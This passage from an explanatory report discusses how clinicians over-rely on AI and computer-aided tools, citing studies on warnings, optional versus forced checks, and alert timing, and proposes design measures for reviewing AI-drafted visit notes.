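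Telling people about a tool's weaknesses may help. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people who knew the tool's possible drawbacks beforehand relied on it less and kept its benefits. Lyell's students were also warned but still missed most of the errors that triggered no alert, so a hospital shouldn't count on a warning. It can test whether clinicians neglect unflagged text by planting errors that the software doesn't flag. If clinicians catch fewer of these errors with the tool on than with it off, they are neglecting unflagged text.

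### Checklists and forced steps

Clinicians might not use an optional check. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, students who could choose whether to see the computer's marks on a mammogram asked for them on only 34% of trials. Clinicians could similarly leave source links unopened if they have to click to see the source.

Reviewers may respond to a compulsory step without thinking about it. Before they saw any hidden predictions, Jabbour's clinicians had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not predict that the patient had the condition, and that they should judge for themselves. They still withheld more of the needed treatments. Lyell's students had to respond to every alert by removing the drug or giving a reason to keep it. When the alert was false, they left out the safe drug 64% of the time, compared with 7% without alerts.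 Removing the drug was easier than justifying it, and looked more cautious.

People may also agree with any statement a form presents, as the clinicians who checked the scribe audit's findings perhaps did. Clinicians would probably tick a compulsory box labelled "I have checked the allergies" on almost every note. A better design would have the clinician enter the allergy or dose from the source and the software compare it with the draft.

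Forced entries take too long to use for every statement. At five seconds each, 30 would take two and a half minutes, so they should cover only facts that are easy to get wrong and dangerous if wrong.

Flags may work best after the clinician's first reading, as computer marks did in the mammogram experiment. However, in an eye-tracking study cited in the mammogram paper, people who expected to see marks later looked at less of the image during their own search. For a visit note, the software could wait until the clinician presses "sign" and then list any critical fact that appears in the transcript but not in the note.
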